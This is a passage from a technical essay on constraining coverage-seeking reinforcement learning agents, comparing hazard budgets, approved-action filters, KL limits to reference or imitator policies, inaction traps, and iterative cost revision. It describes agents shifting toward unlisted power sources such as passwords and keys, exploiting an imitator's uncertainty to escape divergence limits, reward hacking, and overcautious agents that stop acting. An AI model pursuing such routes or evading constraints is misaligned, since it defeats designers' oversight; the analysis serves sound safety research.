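A second budget also shifts the agent's time to other states. Suppose one of the three "ordinary" states is a computer terminal whose value nobody has noticed. The agent spends 10 percent of its time there without any constraint and 15 percent with the limit on hazards. If the designer then forbids the three recognized power-giving states, the terminal's share rises to 30 percent. In the same way, a budget for money could push an agent towards passwords.

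The designer must also decide whether to constrain acquiring power or having it. In the grid, limiting the agent to taking the key once per episode has no effect on the share of time it holds the key, since the timetable above requires taking it only once. Limiting how long the agent may hold the key does change that share. If the agent may hold it for 40 of 160 steps, it can spend 20 steps in each state without the key and 4 in each state with it, for an entropy of 3.58 bits.

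A cost on money works only if the program records how much money the agent has. But if that amount is part of the state description used to measure coverage, the agent has a reason to gather money for the sake of variety. The designer can avoid this by keeping two records, one for calculating costs and one for calculating entropy, and including the amount of money only in the first.

### Only approved actions

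None of these charges applies to an action that nobody thought about. Arbital's article on nearest unblocked strategies instead recommends that an AI use only strategies from conservative categories that people have actively approved.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, 20 of them harmful, and the designers have time to inspect 400. They judge all 400 correctly and find eight harmful states.

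| Rule | States the agent covers | Time in harmful states | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid what the designers found harmful | 992 | 1.2% | 9.95 bits |
| Allow only what they found harmless | 392 | 0 | 8.61 bits |

The second rule removes the remaining harm but also 60 percent of the states. This is a large loss for an agent meant to prepare for unknown tasks, because the missing states are the ones people know least about.

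Mistakes on a list of approved states also matter more, because each approved state gets 1/392 of the agent's time instead of 1/1,000. If the designers approved a room without noticing a master key in it, the agent would spend about two and a half times as long there as it would without any rule.

*Guardian* shows how a program can enforce such a list. The learning agent proposes an action, and a separate module replaces it with the closest permitted one before the agent acts. The program also ignores forbidden actions when it estimates how much reward will follow, so the agent doesn't learn to expect rewards it can't collect. A hard filter needn't make an agent useless. On 26 Atari video games, the method's average score was 45 percent higher than that of earlier methods combining recorded and new experience.

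But *Guardian* assumes that the rule for sorting actions is already given. If that rule forbids a few known dangers and permits everything else, the module will, by design, carry out the nearest unblocked action. Approving actions one at a time can also overlook their combined effect. Picking up a paper clip, bending it and pushing it into a lock might each be approved, even though the sequence opens the door.

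### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer can avoid sorting states altogether by choosing a reference policy, such as a record of how people behave in the building, and limiting how far the agent may depart from it. Wolf and colleagues include this option in their framework for constrained coverage. If d is the agent's occupancy measure and r is that of the reference, the constraint is

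D(d‖r) ≤ the designer's allowance

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This puts a price on every departure, whether or not anyone anticipated it. A reference that never holds the key makes the divergence infinite for an agent that does, so any finite allowance bans the key completely.

More often, the reference does a little of everything. Suppose that it spends 90 percent of its time in the three ordinary states, 6 percent in the three power-giving ones and 4 percent in the four hazards. If the agent can move freely, the most even permitted spread is

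d(s) ∝ r(s)ʷ

where w falls from 1 to 0 as the allowance grows.

| Allowance | Ordinary states | Power-giving states | Hazards | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 2.17 bits |
| 0.05 bits | 81% | 11% | 8% | 2.51 bits |
| 0.30 bits | 67% | 17% | 16% | 2.91 bits |
| 0.82 bits | 48% | 24% | 27% | 3.22 bits |
| 1.55 bits or more | 30% | 30% | 40% | 3.32 bits |

With an allowance of 0.30 bits, the agent has almost as much coverage as with the 10 percent hazard limit, and it spends 17 percent of its time in power-giving states instead of 45 percent. But it spends more time in hazards, because the constraint limits departures towards a hot plate no more strictly than other departures.

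Combining the two constraints brings back displacement. If the designer keeps the allowance at 0.30 bits and also holds hazards at the reference's 4 percent, the agent uses its whole allowance on power, and its time in power-giving states rises from 17 to 26 percent. To prevent this, the designer would have to reduce the allowance when adding the cost.

The main drawback of this remedy is that it reduces coverage, since exploring means going where the reference rarely goes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes the same drawback for agents trained on rewards. A penalty on divergence is the most common way to stop such agents from exploiting errors in a learned reward, but it also limits how much they can learn.

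### When the reference is an imitation

Designers rarely have a trusted policy in a form a program can use, so they usually train a model to imitate one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to the imitator may not keep it close to the people being imitated. A good imitator has to remain uncertain about situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take, and an agent can exploit this.

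Even a small error in the imitator can cause trouble. Suppose that the trusted people never enter the power-giving states, but the imitator can't rule out that they would, so it spends 1 percent of its time there. An agent can then spend 10 percent of its time in those states while diverging from the imitator by only 0.21 bits, even though its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the behavior it has seen and gives more weight to shorter programs. Let E be an event that has never happened before, and U the agent's utility function. When E occurs, some policy achieves any chosen value v below the best possible one, while its divergence from the imitator stays below

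[constant + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ)] / log 2

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far.

The proof pairs each explanation with a rival that makes the same predictions until E happens and then pursues the agent's goal. The rival's program is only slightly longer, and no past observation can tell the two apart, so the imitator can't rule the rival out. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the rival keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. Even an allowance of 0.01 bits per step adds up to 100 bits over 10,000 steps, which is more than enough for the switch if the agent saves it for the right moment.

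More training data for the imitator hardly helps, because the bound changes only as simple, unprecedented events become rarer, and they do so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning while penalizing its divergence from a purely predictive base model. The agent exploited the probability that the base model still gave to simple behavior. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

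The theorem doesn't apply to state entropy, which isn't a utility function over single histories. The underlying problem may still be worse for agents rewarded for coverage. A reward maximizer has to wait for an unprecedented event, whereas a coverage seeker seeks out unfamiliar states, where the imitator's predictions are most uncertain.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, and they prove that this would avoid the problem. The ideal version requires too much computation to build, so nobody can yet test it. A coverage seeker would also need help often, because it would keep reaching places where no one had shown it what to do.

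### Penalties that stop the agent altogether

A designer who responds to these gaps by penalizing more behavior may end up with an agent that does nothing. In the SafeLife experiments, a penalty weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They train language-model agents for jobs such as making phone calls, where the agent must follow rules that don't affect whether it succeeds, like calling only during business hours.

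Their clearest test used mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters three times on each of five reward signals. When the only signal was a penalty for invalid steps, the model's success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the safest way to avoid an invalid step was not to attempt any. Adding a credit for progress prevented this collapse in one run out of three. The three signals without a penalty worked in every run.

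The penalty worked much better when added to a reward for the outcome. The table compares a small model trained only on the outcome with one also penalized for destructive commands, both on a set of command-line tasks.

| Average per episode | Outcome only | Outcome and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12% | 10% |
| Violations | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the normal variation between runs. Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific bad actions, never a lack of progress, and keeping the outcome reward as the main signal. They also recommend giving credit for the compliant alternative and demonstrating it if the agent is unlikely to find it. Without that credit and demonstration, their agents didn't reliably learn to be both successful and compliant. Badly chosen rules also caused harm in simulated airline customer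 service, where generic rules such as confirming before a call led the agent to avoid the risky calls altogether.

A coverage seeker is partly protected from the trap because standing still gives it zero entropy. If it can find the best permitted policy, it will keep moving as long as its budget allows. Costs on movement itself can still trap it. With the attainable utility penalty as the cost function and a budget of zero, even an ideal coverage seeker in the grid could never leave cell 1, because every step changes its ability to pursue some goal. A weak learner can also fall into the trap under milder constraints, as some of the overcautious explorers did in earlier experiments.

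Li and Shi identified their penalties by hand, so their method doesn't solve the problem of routes to power that the designer hasn't listed. It does show that a designer can penalize known routes without making the agent useless, as long as another reward still gives it something to do.

### Revising the costs

*Conservative Agency* treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designers observe the agent's behavior, correct the reward and let the agent adapt. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating an incomplete goal supports this approach, and Armstrong's idea of learning the general rule behind several patches could reduce the number of rounds needed.

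An agent rewarded for coverage soon reveals routes to power that the designers left off their list, but only by taking them. If it can move freely and spreads its visits evenly over 1,000 states, it has about a 95 percent chance of visiting any given state within 3,000 steps. Revising the list afterwards therefore works better for power that the designers can take back, such as a key, than for power they can't, such as a copied password.

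The order of the revisions also matters. Suppose the three power-giving states in the ten-state example are holding money, knowing a password and carrying a key, and the designers forbid things one at a time.

| Forbidden so far | Time in each power-giving state still allowed | Total time in power-giving states |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% |
| Hazards | 16.7% | 50% |
| Hazards and money | 20% | 40% |
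| Hazards, money and the password | 25% | 25% |
| Hazards, money, the password and the key | – | 0 |

The first revision makes the agent spend more time in power-giving states, and the total doesn't fall below its original level until the third. The agent uses the key most just before the designers forbid it. If they had forbidden money before the hazards, the total would have fallen immediately, from 30 to 22 percent. Designers who expect to find routes to power one at a time can avoid the early increase if, when they first put a cost on hazards, they also limit the power-giving states they already know about.
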